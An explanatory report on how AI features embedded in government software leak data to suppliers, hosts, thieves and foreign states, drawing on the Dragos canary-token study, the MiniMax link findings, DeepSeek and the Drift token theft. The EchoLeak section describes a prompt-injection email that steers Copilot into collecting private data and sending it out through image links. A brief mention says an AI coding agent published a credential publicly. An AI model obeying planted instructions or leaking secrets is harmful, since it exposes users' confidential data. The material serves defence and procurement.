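# How AI tools in defence, government and public services can send data to outsiders

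## The parts of an AI system and the places where data can leave

Ministries, armed forces and public services now do much of their daily work in software with artificial intelligence built in. An official might ask a word processor to shorten a report, or a casework product to draft a reply to a citizen. The software sends text to a model, a program trained on large amounts of data, and the model returns an answer. Running the model, which engineers call inference, often takes place on another company's computer, sometimes in another country, and companies along the way may keep copies of what passes through. A file can therefore leave a government's control even when nobody has broken in and the model has worked as intended.

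Defence ministries and civilian departments buy from the same few developers. *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, by the campaign group Privacy International, mentions $200 million contracts that the Pentagon offered to companies such as Google and xAI. It also describes Consult, a tool British officials use to sort the public's answers to government consultations. The government built Consult itself, but the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Privacy International found little information on how such tools store the personal data in those answers or who else can access it.

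### What "embedded" means

An embedded AI feature is part of a product, such as a word processor, casework system, phone or border-crossing camera, that people bought for another purpose. Often nobody in the organisation chose the feature, because the supplier added it in an update to software already under contract. *Not sensitive?*, by lawyers at Mallesons, notes that this often happens without explicit notice to the user.

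Rules for buying AI tend to miss such features. In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the federal rules in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). They exempt widely sold products that have AI built in, such as a word processor, and agencies have to judge which products qualify. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) likewise leaves "incidental" uses such as grammar checks out of its AI policy, and accepts in *Appendix A* that such uses will grow. These exemptions sensibly spare agencies a full impact assessment for a spelling checker. But a grammar checker that runs on a remote server still sends the whole paragraph to that server, as a chatbot would, whether or not it is exempt.

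The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* treats embedded AI as a separate form of deployment and tells officials to understand a product's architecture before they adopt it. It singles out transcription tools that join online meetings and silently upload the recording to an AI service.

It is hard to say how common embedded AI features are in government. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) asked about them for its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), but only twelve of the seventy-seven people it approached replied. Four of the twelve had embedded AI available to some or all of their users, and five said they had not implemented it. The second figure may be too high, because a feature added by a software update can be running before anyone has decided to implement it.

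In February 2026, the European Parliament switched off the built-in AI features on lawmakers' tablets and other work devices. Computing reported in *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* that the Parliament's IT staff had no way to be sure where the features would send data. They told colleagues in an email, which TechRadar quoted in *EU Parliament bans AI use on government work devices*, that some features "use cloud services to carry out tasks that could be handled locally".

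### One request, followed through the system

The example from here on is an imagined ministry with 2,000 staff that decides applications from firms and citizens and handles the appeals. It does all this work in one casework product, which it has rented for years. In a routine update, the supplier adds a document assistant. The supplier runs the product on a cloud company's servers and gets the model from an AI developer, so the assistant depends on three companies. A caseworker opens an application and asks the assistant to summarise everything the applicant has written before.

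Her device holds the open document, whatever she has recently copied, and some temporary files. It may also have AI features built in by the maker of the phone or the operating system. These features can work on the same text, and the casework supplier has no control over them.

The application (the casework product itself) holds the case records, her identity and her access rights. It also assembles the prompt, which is the text sent to the model. To do this, it looks up relevant passages in the ministry's documents and adds them to her question, a step called retrieval. The retrieval store is an index of the ministry's files that usually holds copied passages and strings of numbers that represent the passages' meaning.

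Retrieval has a security advantage over training a model on the same files, because the application can restrict the search to documents that the user is allowed to open. The UK Government knows of no way to preserve such restrictions once a model has been trained on the documents. But the restriction depends on the ministry's access rights, which are often too broad in old file systems. The UK Government warns that an AI search tool can return sensitive files that a user had always been able to open but did not know existed.

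The prompt then travels to the model endpoint, the network address at which the model receives text. A one-line question may arrive with several pages of case file attached. Answering it does not alter the model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers, so the text remains at the endpoint only if the operator stores it. Data may make more than one trip before the user sees an answer. According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams, takes the model's response, looks up further material from the customer's files and runs security and compliance checks before showing the user an answer.

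All of this leaves records, and the fullest list of them for any one product is probably in Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), a template for public bodies that are considering Copilot. Because it is the supplier's own account, it is better evidence of what data Microsoft admits to holding than of what Microsoft does with that data. Microsoft stores each prompt and response, with citations to the files behind the answer, as the user's activity history. It encrypts this history in storage and promises not to train its foundation models on it unless the customer instructs it to. Separate system logs record how the service is running, and some of their fields identify individual people. Microsoft says that telemetry, the data that software reports to its maker about its use, its errors or the device, excludes names, email addresses and the content of files.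 But when an official clicks the thumbs-down icon and fills in the feedback form, the report may include the prompt, the response, samples of the content and extra log files. The ministry's own staff may also send files to a support engineer when something breaks.

Connectors give the assistant ongoing access to other systems, such as mail or a file store. A connector holds credentials and can reach everything they give access to. Microsoft offers connectors that bring content from outside services into the index that Copilot searches. Copilot also sends queries out to the Bing search engine if administrators allow web search, and according to the template, these queries may contain personal data. Customers can also attach other companies' applications, which handle data under their own terms.

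The last part is administration and updates. It holds the settings, the access keys and the controls for changing every other part, including the list of companies that receive data. For example, Microsoft added the AI developer Anthropic to Copilot as a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on the supplier's behalf. From 7 January 2026, Microsoft switched Anthropic's models on by default for most commercial customers outside the United Kingdom, the EU and EFTA countries such as Norway and Switzerland. It did not offer the models in its government clouds, but not every public body uses one. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), in *Data access*, advised agencies to disable the option until they had formally evaluated whether the models were suitable.

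The defaults for European customers are less clear. Microsoft describes a separate setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint that is on by default for customer accounts created in those European countries after 25 March 2026. It turns on models that process data outside the EU Data Boundary, the area where Microsoft otherwise commits to keeping European customers' data. But Microsoft's notice about the May 2026 release for Word said the setting was off by default in the same countries. An administrator who read only one of these pages could be wrong about the default, so it is best to check the settings page, as Microsoft also advises.

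### Architectural and behavioural channels

Every path described so far in the ministry's system is an architectural channel, meaning that data leaves because of how people have built, connected, hosted or governed the system, whatever the model does. The case file would reach the AI developer's endpoint even if the model's answer were perfect. In a behavioural channel, data leaves because of how the model acts or answers, for example after someone has misled it with a planted instruction. Official documents do not always separate the two. The UK Government uses "data leakage" only for the behavioural kind, in which a model's responses reveal confidential information. A department could test carefully for those leaks and still miss an architectural one, such as an outside company storing its prompts.

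The two kinds can also combine, as they did in EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that came to light in 2025. According to NCSC-IE, the attacker sends the target an email containing instructions written for Copilot. If the retrieval step picks up that email when the user later asks Copilot a question, the model follows the instructions and gathers private information from earlier chats. The system then sends that information to the attacker's servers without the user clicking on anything.

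A language model only produces text, and the software around it determines what that text can do. Suppose the same email reaches the ministry, but the assistant can only display plain text on the caseworker's screen. The misled model writes a strange summary, perhaps with details from another file that she was entitled to open anyway, and nothing reaches the attacker. Now suppose the model and email are the same, but the application loads pictures from any web address that appears in an answer. The model can write the private details into the address of a picture on the attacker's server, and the application sends them there when it requests the picture.

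Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives a further reason to focus on the design. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that language models are "inherently confusable" because they cannot reliably tell an instruction from the material they are processing, and that no patch will fix this. The sensible aim is therefore to limit the damage. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the NCSC advises using fixed safeguards to constrain what the system can do and giving the model no more privileges than the people it deals with. The French and German cyber security agencies, ANSSI and BSI, also recommend restricting these systems' access rights in *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026).

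A closed design can still leak data within the organisation. If the assistant has wider access rights than the caseworker using it, it can show her a file that only her director should see, either because it was misled or simply because it was answering her request.

### What a leak requires, and who receives the data

Data can leak to an outsider only if the system contains sensitive data, a path leads out, and someone at the far end can read what arrives. A ministry that uses the assistant only on published leaflets has no sensitive data to leak this way. If the model runs on the ministry's own machines with no outside connection, there is no path out. Strong encryption prevents the telecoms company that carries the traffic from reading it, because the company does not have the key. Encryption does not, on its own, prevent the operator of the endpoint from reading the data, because an ordinary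 model needs readable text to work on.

The conditions also help in interpreting the European Parliament's case. OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026) lists no actual harm. The Parliament had sensitive data and a path to outside servers, but could not determine whether the third condition was met. Switching the features off was a reasonable response to that uncertainty, but it is not evidence that anyone read lawmakers' mail.

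The outsiders who might receive the data have very different rights and motives. The supplier has a contract with the ministry and legitimate reasons to see some of the data. A subprocessor usually has a contract only with the supplier, and the ministry may know it only as a name on a list. A criminal intruder has no right to any of the data and typically wants money. A foreign state can also break in, generally with more skill and resources than a criminal. If the supplier or a subprocessor falls under its jurisdiction, the state can instead legally compel that company to hand over data or give access. The data then leaves through access the company already had, so the ministry's security team sees nothing unusual. Fear of such legal orders contributed to earlier bans on the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. The same risk applies just as much to an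 American supplier serving a European ministry.

Staff can also send data out through paths that aren't on any plan of the system, by pasting a file into an unapproved chatbot. Eleven of NCSC-IE's twelve respondents were concerned about this.

### How governments grade information

Whether data counts as sensitive depends partly on its formal grade, which governments base on the harm that disclosure would do. The lowest level is material that anyone may see. The next is the ordinary business of government, which Britain and Australia mark OFFICIAL. Some countries have further grades between this level and the highest two, SECRET and TOP SECRET. In the American system, disclosing secret information could be expected to cause "serious damage" to national security, and disclosing top secret information "exceptionally grave damage". The grade determines who may read a document and which computers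 may hold it, and these limits also apply to AI features. In the parliamentary answer *Government Departments*, the British minister Feryal Clark (2025) confirmed that the government's classification policy applies to the use of all tools. Australia's DTA (2025) distinguishes public AI tools, including features embedded in other services, from enterprise tools that an agency can configure for classified material.

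Grades are easiest to assign to single documents, but an assistant can combine documents, and small items can become sensitive in combination. An inspector's calendar entry, a hotel booking and a request for an interpreter are each routine, but together they may reveal the date and target of an unannounced inspection. Security officials call this aggregation. In a paper archive or a badly organised shared drive, the effort of finding the pieces gave some protection. A retrieval store removes that effort because it is designed to find scattered pieces and put them together in one prompt. Logs also combine information, over a longer period. A year of questions from 2,000 officials would show which firms the ministry was investigating and which appeals it expected to lose, even if every file behind those questions carried the lowest grade.

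## Text sent to a remotely hosted model

The caseworker's request to summarise an applicant's earlier letters is about a dozen words long, but the casework product sends the model thousands of words. It does this because a language model keeps no memory between requests and can use only what arrives with each one. The product combines her question with the supplier's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the passages that retrieval found, and sends them together. If she asks a follow-up question, it sends nearly all of this again, along with the first answer.

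Engineers measure text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a 6,000-token prompt holds about 4,500 words, nearly all of them instructions and text from the case file.

### Why encryption stops at the provider

The product encrypts the prompt before sending it, normally with TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages. The sending computer and the provider's server agree on a secret key, which the server uses to decrypt the prompt on arrival. This often happens at a gateway that checks the customer's account before passing the request to the machines that run the model.

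The provider's software must have the prompt in readable form for the model to work. It splits the text into tokens, replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, and uses those numbers to calculate the answer one token at a time. A scrambled prompt would produce different numbers and a useless answer. Anyone with the list can turn the numbers back into text.

Suppliers often advertise that they encrypt data in transit and at rest, meaning while it crosses the network and while it is stored on disk. This does not stop the provider's software, or staff with access to the running system, from reading the prompt while it is being processed. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data from the machine's operator, is meant to prevent such access, but an ordinary endpoint does not have it.

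### What the provider can keep

Providers have ordinary reasons to keep a prompt after answering it, though they could delete it immediately. Many cache the calculations for the opening part of a prompt, usually for minutes or hours, so that a follow-up question takes less computation to answer. Engineers log requests to trace faults. Automatic filters screen text for signs of abuse, such as a request for help with a weapon, and staff may read the flagged text. A provider may also want to keep prompts and answers to train later models.

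Providers differ in how long they keep customers' text. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for developers let it keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, with exemptions for customers it approved. Anthropic's published terms that year let it keep text for up to two years if its filters had flagged the text as breaking its usage rules. Both companies promised not to train on business customers' text by default.

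A provider's promise not to train on a customer's text does not limit how long the provider keeps the text or who may read it in the meantime. A buyer could easily mistake protection from training for protection from storage at OpenRouter, an American company that passes customers' requests on to many model hosts. According to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), turning off training in the account settings steers requests away from hosts that train on data but not from hosts that store it. To avoid hosts that may store it, the customer has to change a second setting, which allows data collection by default.

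"Zero retention" offers more protection, but it usually has exceptions. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (Song, 2026) relays an account of OpenRouter's documentation, which defines zero retention as storing no prompts or responses after processing, except on essential safety paths. The documentation treats safety retention separately from training, so a host may keep prompts to prevent misuse even when the customer has refused training. This exception is probably small for most firms. But a ministry that handles asylum claims or complaints against the police sends a lot of text about violence, and filters for violent requests will presumably flag more of it. The provider would then keep some of the most sensitive files for longest.

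The promise also covers only the company that makes it. Even if the AI developer deletes everything immediately, the casework supplier may still have the prompt in its own logs.

### 180 million tokens a day

If each of the ministry's 2,000 staff makes 15 requests a day, at 6,000 tokens a request, the ministry sends out 180 million tokens a day. If the AI developer keeps each request for 30 days, it holds 5.4 billion tokens by the end of the first month and about that many from then on, because it deletes old requests about as fast as new ones arrive. That figure assumes that everyone works every day; with 22 working days in the period, the total is just under 4 billion. Much of the text is repeated, because the same instructions and chat history are sent many times. The count also leaves out the answers, which a provider normally stores as well.

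The daily figure measures how much text the provider handles, and the 30-day figure measures how much it holds in storage. Steps that reduce one often do not change the other.

| Change | Tokens sent per day | Tokens in the provider's storage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 million | 5.4 billion |
| Provider promises not to train on the text | 180 million | 5.4 billion |
| Provider moves the work to another country | 180 million | 5.4 billion |
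| Provider keeps text for 7 days | 180 million | 1.26 billion |
| Provider keeps nothing | 180 million | 0, apart from exceptions |
| Retrieval adds fewer passages, halving each prompt | 90 million | 2.7 billion |
| Only 500 staff have the assistant | 45 million | 1.35 billion |
| A third of requests go to a model on the ministry's own machines | 120 million | 3.6 billion |
| A second company also keeps a 30-day copy | 180 million | 5.4 billion at each company |

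Exceptions to "zero retention" can add up. If filters flag one request in a thousand and the provider keeps flagged text for two years, it still ends up holding about 131 million tokens.

Shorter prompts, fewer users and local processing lower both figures without requiring the ministry to trust the provider. However, a model that sees fewer passages will sometimes miss the relevant one. Some governments instead restrict what staff may send. According to anoni.net, Taiwan's Executive Yuan has barred its staff since 2023 from giving generative AI confidential or personal information, though it allows closed models on its own premises depending on the grade of the material. Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office told government staff in July 2026 not to enter classified or personal data into external AI platforms. Neither rule is easy to follow with an embedded assistant, because the software, rather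 than the official, picks most of the text that goes into the prompt.

### Theft from storage and theft on arrival

Retention matters most when an outsider gets into storage, because only stored prompts can be stolen this way. The American hosting company Together AI had kept samples of customers' prompts from June and July 2026. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an AI coding agent published one of the company's credentials in a public code repository. An outsider used the credential to download samples, then tried out secrets found in them. The samples came from requests to three Chinese models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, but the models' origin was unrelated to the leak.

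Zero retention gives much less protection against a thief who copies requests as they arrive. The best evidence comes from the American industrial security company Dragos, whose chief research officer, HD Moore (2026), published the results of a test with bait in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November 2026. The fullest press account is The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

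From July to November, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and login credentials, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Security researchers call such bait canary tokens. When somebody opened a link or tried a key, the team could tell which prompt it came from and which company had received that prompt.

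The bait exposed thefts at three hosting companies, the earliest from mid-July, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. At one, a thief took every request the team sent during a few short windows in late October, along with a couple of hundred AWS keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. Some of the stolen keys came from requests the host had rejected before any model ran, so The Hacker News concludes that the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived.

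Some of the requests stolen from the other two hosts carried a zero-retention flag. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. That is true of text that arrives during the break-in, which in the ministry's case would be up to 180 million tokens a day. The flag still protects text sent before the break-in, provided that the host honoured it. Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because these went through the same machines, though the bait cannot show how many.

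### The companies behind the company

The ministry's assistant already depends on three companies, and a supplier can add a fourth without changing anything on the caseworker's screen, as Microsoft did when it added Anthropic to Copilot. Whether a customer got Anthropic's models by default did not depend on how sensitive its files were. A ministry outside Europe with highly sensitive files on an ordinary commercial subscription got them unless an administrator opted out, while an agency with less sensitive files in a government cloud did not get them by default.

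Microsoft publishes the names of its subprocessors, but elsewhere it is harder to see which companies handle the text. An aggregator such as OpenRouter offers one address for many models and sends each request to one of several hosts, and that host may pass it to someone else. Each company decrypts the text, reads where to send it and encrypts it again for the next leg, so the customer's encryption protects it only as far as the first company. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) quotes Moore's statement that "every hop can see the entire prompt and response."

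Dragos found people taking advantage of this without breaking in anywhere. On one marketplace for model access, sellers offered the lowest price, turned on logging and read what came through. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One seller, using a Mac on French home broadband, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. One of the keys this seller tried had gone to a different company, a router that was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without its customers' knowledge. The company has since told Dragos that it has stopped doing this.

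A ministry is unlikely to buy knowingly from such a marketplace, but it could still end up using one through a supplier's supplier. The router's customers had not chosen the marketplace either. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify.

Chinese officials also worry about data leaving their country. Anthropic and OpenAI do not officially serve users in mainland China, so many Chinese developers reach their models through relay services, which sell access to foreign and domestic models through a single interface. In a notice of 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that using these services could lead to leaks and unauthorised transfers of data across borders. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports the ministry as saying that some relays kept users' data on their servers without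 adequate encryption, and that operators might leak or sell it. The ministry accepted that legitimate relays exist. Its warning was general, and Jiang reports no specific theft, but Dragos later caught people exploiting the weakness it describes.

Text that people send to a Chinese AI service may also reach an American company, even if they never chose a relay. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating the AI developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, after Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that both had been routing sensitive user data to its Claude models. The investigation doesn't confirm the allegation, and Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with both companies and made the allegation in a report accusing Chinese developers of misusing Claude.

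Dragos's results also strengthen the European Parliament's case for switching off the AI features on lawmakers' devices. The Parliament's technicians could not establish where the text went, and they could not always have found out from the hosts and routers in Dragos's study.

### The links in the MiniMax prompts

Dragos's most widely reported finding concerns a Chinese AI developer that Moore's article did not name. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026) reports that on 26 November Reuters linked the findings to MiniMax, whose models many Western hosts resell. Between July and October, someone or something opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to the developer's models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked for zero retention or no data collection.

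OpenRouter had already warned its paying customers by email. Citing that email, Song reports that the links were opened between 40 and 130 hours after each request finished. When the researcher ran the same test through the same hosts with other companies' models, there was no such access, with one exception, which makes a fault at the hosts an unlikely explanation.

Three hosts, Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake, told OpenRouter that they had forwarded requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax, the developer. Choosing one of these hosts therefore did not keep customers' text from the developer. StreamLake blamed a mistake in its scheduling configuration and warned that third parties might have read or kept the content of requests from before 22 October.

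MiniMax replied publicly on 24 November. It said a security monitoring system had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It acknowledged that these requests included zero-retention ones. It has switched the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it has confirmed and deleted the links from its logs. It said it had found no evidence that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

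Much of the evidence fits this account. Checking links for malicious pages is a common security practice, and a scanner working through a stored list could easily run days late. Nobody used the AWS keys in the test prompts, which a thief would probably have tried. But even by MiniMax's own account, it stored part of the content of requests that customers had asked it not to store. A single link in a ministry's request can reveal the name of a case or let an outsider open a shared document.

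Two other observations fit less well. After the link-opening stopped on 22 October, a program on a different cloud service tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only in those sent to this developer's models. The secret link from one prompt also appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. MiniMax would not comment on either observation, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

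The Feishu episode is the strongest sign that people, and not only programs, handled the stored material. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it needed a saved copy of the full link. The Hacker News infers that the poster was reading a saved copy of the full prompt, but the link could have come from MiniMax's security logs, which the company says contained links. The people in the chat may have been staff looking into Dragos's disclosure. The episode does establish that the link was still available to people more than three weeks after the request, regardless of the flag set on that request. None of the published evidence shows a Chinese state body reading the prompts.

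A large American provider, like the Chinese ones, visited a secret link, and it kept returning for more than two months after a single request. This is less surprising than MiniMax's case because the request went to a search service, whose job includes opening web pages, but two months is still a long time to keep visiting a link after one request.

In response, OpenRouter dropped three hosts and removed the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints. In its statement, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it says that some of the 125 lost the label only as a precaution, and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It has not named the three hosts, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are the three where Dragos found thieves. It plans to run tests like Moore's continuously and will ask for validation before restoring the label.

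A ministry could use the same method by putting invented case files with unique links into its own system and watching for visits to those links. A visit would be good evidence that somebody had kept or passed on the text, and at MiniMax it was enough to get an admission within a week. A lack of visits would be much weaker evidence that nobody had, because canary tokens catch only readers who act on what they read. An intelligence service that secretly copied every prompt would have no reason to click on a link.

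## Telemetry, plug-ins and connectors around the model

The casework product starts sending data before the caseworker has asked the assistant anything. When she opens it, it registers her device, fetches its settings and reports that she has logged in. As she works, it reports which buttons she presses, how long each answer takes and any errors. This telemetry often goes to different addresses from the prompts, and sometimes to different companies. A ministry could negotiate strict terms for its prompts but have none with the companies that receive the telemetry.

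### What software reports about its users

Most telemetry describes the device and what its user does with the software. A typical report gives the device's model, language and operating system, along with an identifier that stays the same over time. The identifier lets the recipient combine thousands of reports into a history of one person's activity. These reports can be useful to an outsider even if they contain no text from case files. For example, if four people in an appeals unit used the assistant until midnight on the day before a court ruling, an outsider could guess what they were working on.

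Crash reports are riskier because they can contain pieces of documents. When a program fails, a reporting tool gathers details to help engineers find the fault, such as the line of code that failed and the user's last few actions. Some tools also copy part of the program's memory. If the assistant crashes while summarising an applicant's letter, the letter is probably in that memory. Developers can set the tool to remove personal data before sending the report, but it may miss an applicant's name inside an error message because the name looks much like any other text.

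Developers seldom write this reporting code themselves. They add ready-made libraries from other companies to count users, record crashes or offer a help chat. A library runs inside the app with the app's permissions and can send data straight to the library's maker, although the user sees only one app from one company.

### DeepSeek's iPhone app

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had the most popular iPhone app in January 2025. On 6 February, NowSecure (2025), an American app-testing company, published an analysis of the app. A US government order has since cited the analysis. NowSecure ran the app on real devices and examined its traffic. It also used two open-source tools, one to read the app's compiled code and one to watch what the running app passed to Apple's encryption functions.

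NowSecure listed 28 addresses used by the DeepSeek app, only 12 of which were DeepSeek's own. The wording of each address roughly indicates its purpose.

| Destination | Addresses | Apparent use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12 | Chats, chat history, login |
| Volcengine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance | 10 | Device registration, usage logs, performance |
| Intercom, a customer-messaging company | 3 | Help chat and its usage figures |
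| fengkongcloud.com | 2 | Device profiles |
| Sentry, an error-reporting company | 1 | Error reports |

It was hard to tell from the network traffic where the data was going. One Volcengine address led to a server that appeared to be in the United States, on an American telecoms company's network. A ministry that checked only the country and network owner for each connection would have missed the link to ByteDance.

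The app had security flaws, but some were narrower than the analysis's summary suggests. The app sent data without encryption to the two fengkongcloud.com addresses, so anyone on the route could read or alter it. That data included the device's language, its operating system and an identifier for the organisation. Apple's software normally blocks unencrypted connections, but DeepSeek had switched this protection off for the whole app. The listed addresses for chats all used encryption, so the analysis doesn't show that prompts crossed the network in readable form, although its summary lists prompt data as at risk.

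NowSecure also found the app using Triple DES, an obsolete encryption method, with a key written into the app, where anyone who takes a copy apart can find it. In the instance the team traced, the app was encrypting a user ID it had generated, which is not very sensitive. A cached file on the phone held a username, a password and encryption keys, though a thief would generally need the unlocked phone to read them.

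The device details the app collects may matter more to a government than its weak encryption. NowSecure's Andrew Hoog told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the app recorded the device's name, which on many iPhones includes the owner's name by default. NowSecure gives the example of two people who ask the same question about nanoparticles. A spy would be far more interested in someone with the latest iPad and a connection through FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, than in someone who looks like a student doing homework.

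NowSecure sells app testing, so it gains when agencies worry about apps, but it says many other apps collect data the same way. It also told organisations they could keep using DeepSeek's model through another host or on their own machines, since the problems it found were in the app.

### What the South Korean regulator found

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated the same service and announced its findings on 24 April 2025. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February. The company had not asked for consent or mentioned the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese recipients, Volcano Engine (the ByteDance business that NowSecure calls Volcengine), received the text of users'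 prompts and information about their devices and networks.

NowSecure's list shows chats going to DeepSeek's own address, so DeepSeek's servers may have passed the prompts on afterwards, which a test on the phone cannot detect. The regulator was able to question the company and got an admission. A buyer who tests an app will learn where the app sends data, but will probably need power over the supplier, or a contract that allows audits, to learn where the data goes next.

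The regulator estimated that the transfers affected about 1.5 million users. That figure appears to be 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which counts returning users again each day. The number of different people was probably much smaller.

DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine's cloud services and, according to GDN Online, that it had sent the information to improve the user experience. It blocked the transfer of prompt text from 10 April, but the regulator still told it to delete the prompts that Volcano Engine already had. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that the regulator credited the company with adding age checks and addressing several of the security weaknesses that foreign media had criticised. DeepSeek had also suspended new downloads in South Korea. ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek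 transferred data to Chinese company without consent* reports that the company acknowledged it had not paid enough attention to the country's data protection law.

A second company held the prompts for weeks or months without the users knowing, and a ministry's prompts could have contained whole case files. This evidence does not show that ByteDance or the Chinese government used the prompts.

### Extensions that read what is on the screen

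A ministry can also lose data through software unrelated to its casework supplier. A browser extension is a small program added to a web browser, for instance to correct writing or block adverts. Many ask for permission to read and change every page the user visits. An extension with that permission can read pages after the browser has decrypted them, so it can copy a case file from the screen or a prompt as the caseworker types it. Similarly, an extension to a code editor, which developers use to write software, can open the files in a project. Legitimate AI helpers need the same permissions, so the permission request does not help a user spot a malicious one.

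In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension with about six million users, had been copying their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and several other assistants. The extension inserted code into the assistant's web page, and the code sent each prompt and answer to Urban VPN's servers. Urban VPN's privacy policy said it shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker. Koi found the same code in seven more extensions from the same publisher, which took the total to over eight million users.

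The copying began with an automatic update in July 2025, so people who had installed the extension earlier to hide their location or reach a blocked website got the new function too. The privacy policy disclosed that the company collected AI prompts, but few people reread a policy after an update. The user numbers show how many browsers had the extension, not how many conversations it copied.

Koi described a similar problem in code editors the following month. Two AI coding assistants for Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code, with about 1.5 million installs between them, worked as advertised but also sent servers in China the full contents of files that developers opened.

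### Connectors and the tokens behind them

An extension can generally read only what its user opens, but a connector can read a mailbox even when its owner is offline. To set one up, the caseworker clicks a button in the AI service, logs in to her mail provider and agrees that the service may read her mail. The mail provider then issues an access token, a long string of characters that represents her agreement. This standard procedure is called OAuth. The AI service stores the token and sends it to the mail provider whenever it requests data from the mailbox.

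This is safer than giving the AI service her password, because the token can cover mail alone and she can cancel it separately. But anyone who presents an ordinary token gets the access that comes with it. The mail provider does not ask for a password or a code from her phone, since she has already logged in. Services can often renew their tokens, so the access may last for months after she has forgotten about it.

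A supplier with hundreds of customers holds tokens for all of them, often in one place. A thief who steals those tokens can enter the customers' systems without attacking them directly. In 2025 this happened to Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites owned by the American software firm Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, a widely used database for sales and customer-support records.

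According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the break-in began at GitHub, where Salesloft stored its program code. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written for Google, describes what the intruder did with the tokens.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder uses Salesloft's GitHub account to download code and explores its systems |
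| Not published | The intruder takes customers' tokens from Drift's cloud account |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder exports data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The intruder reads mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google warns customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen |
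| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back |

Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account by a victim. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying how the records were organised. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare six days after the theft.

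The stolen cases contained 104 access tokens for Cloudflare's own services. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse but replaced them. Customers had pasted tokens like these into support messages. Larsen and colleagues think the intruder mainly wanted such credentials because they could be used to break into more companies.

No government body has been publicly named as a victim, as far as the available lists show. The public tracker *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* lists 31 organisations that disclosed some exposure, all of them companies. But 31 is a small share of 700, and organisations that disclosed nothing wouldn't be listed. Several of the companies, including Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, sell security products that governments use. A ministry that never installed Drift could still have had its contact details and support messages in one of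 these companies' Salesforce accounts.

FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, warned of this indirect exposure in its *Cybersecurity Alert*, reporting that the breach had hit several outside suppliers those firms use. A firm had to find out what its suppliers had connected to Drift as well as what it had connected itself.

At Elastic, a search software company on the tracker, the intruder did not reach the Salesforce account but may have been able to read incoming mail in one mailbox connected to Drift. A few of those messages contained credentials that might still have worked.

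The intruder did not need to mislead Drift's AI chat agent, only to use its tokens elsewhere. Clari/Salesloft say that genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of network addresses, so customers could have refused the intruder's logins by accepting Drift's tokens only from those addresses. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions for all connections to outside companies and has begun replacing the credentials for these services every week.

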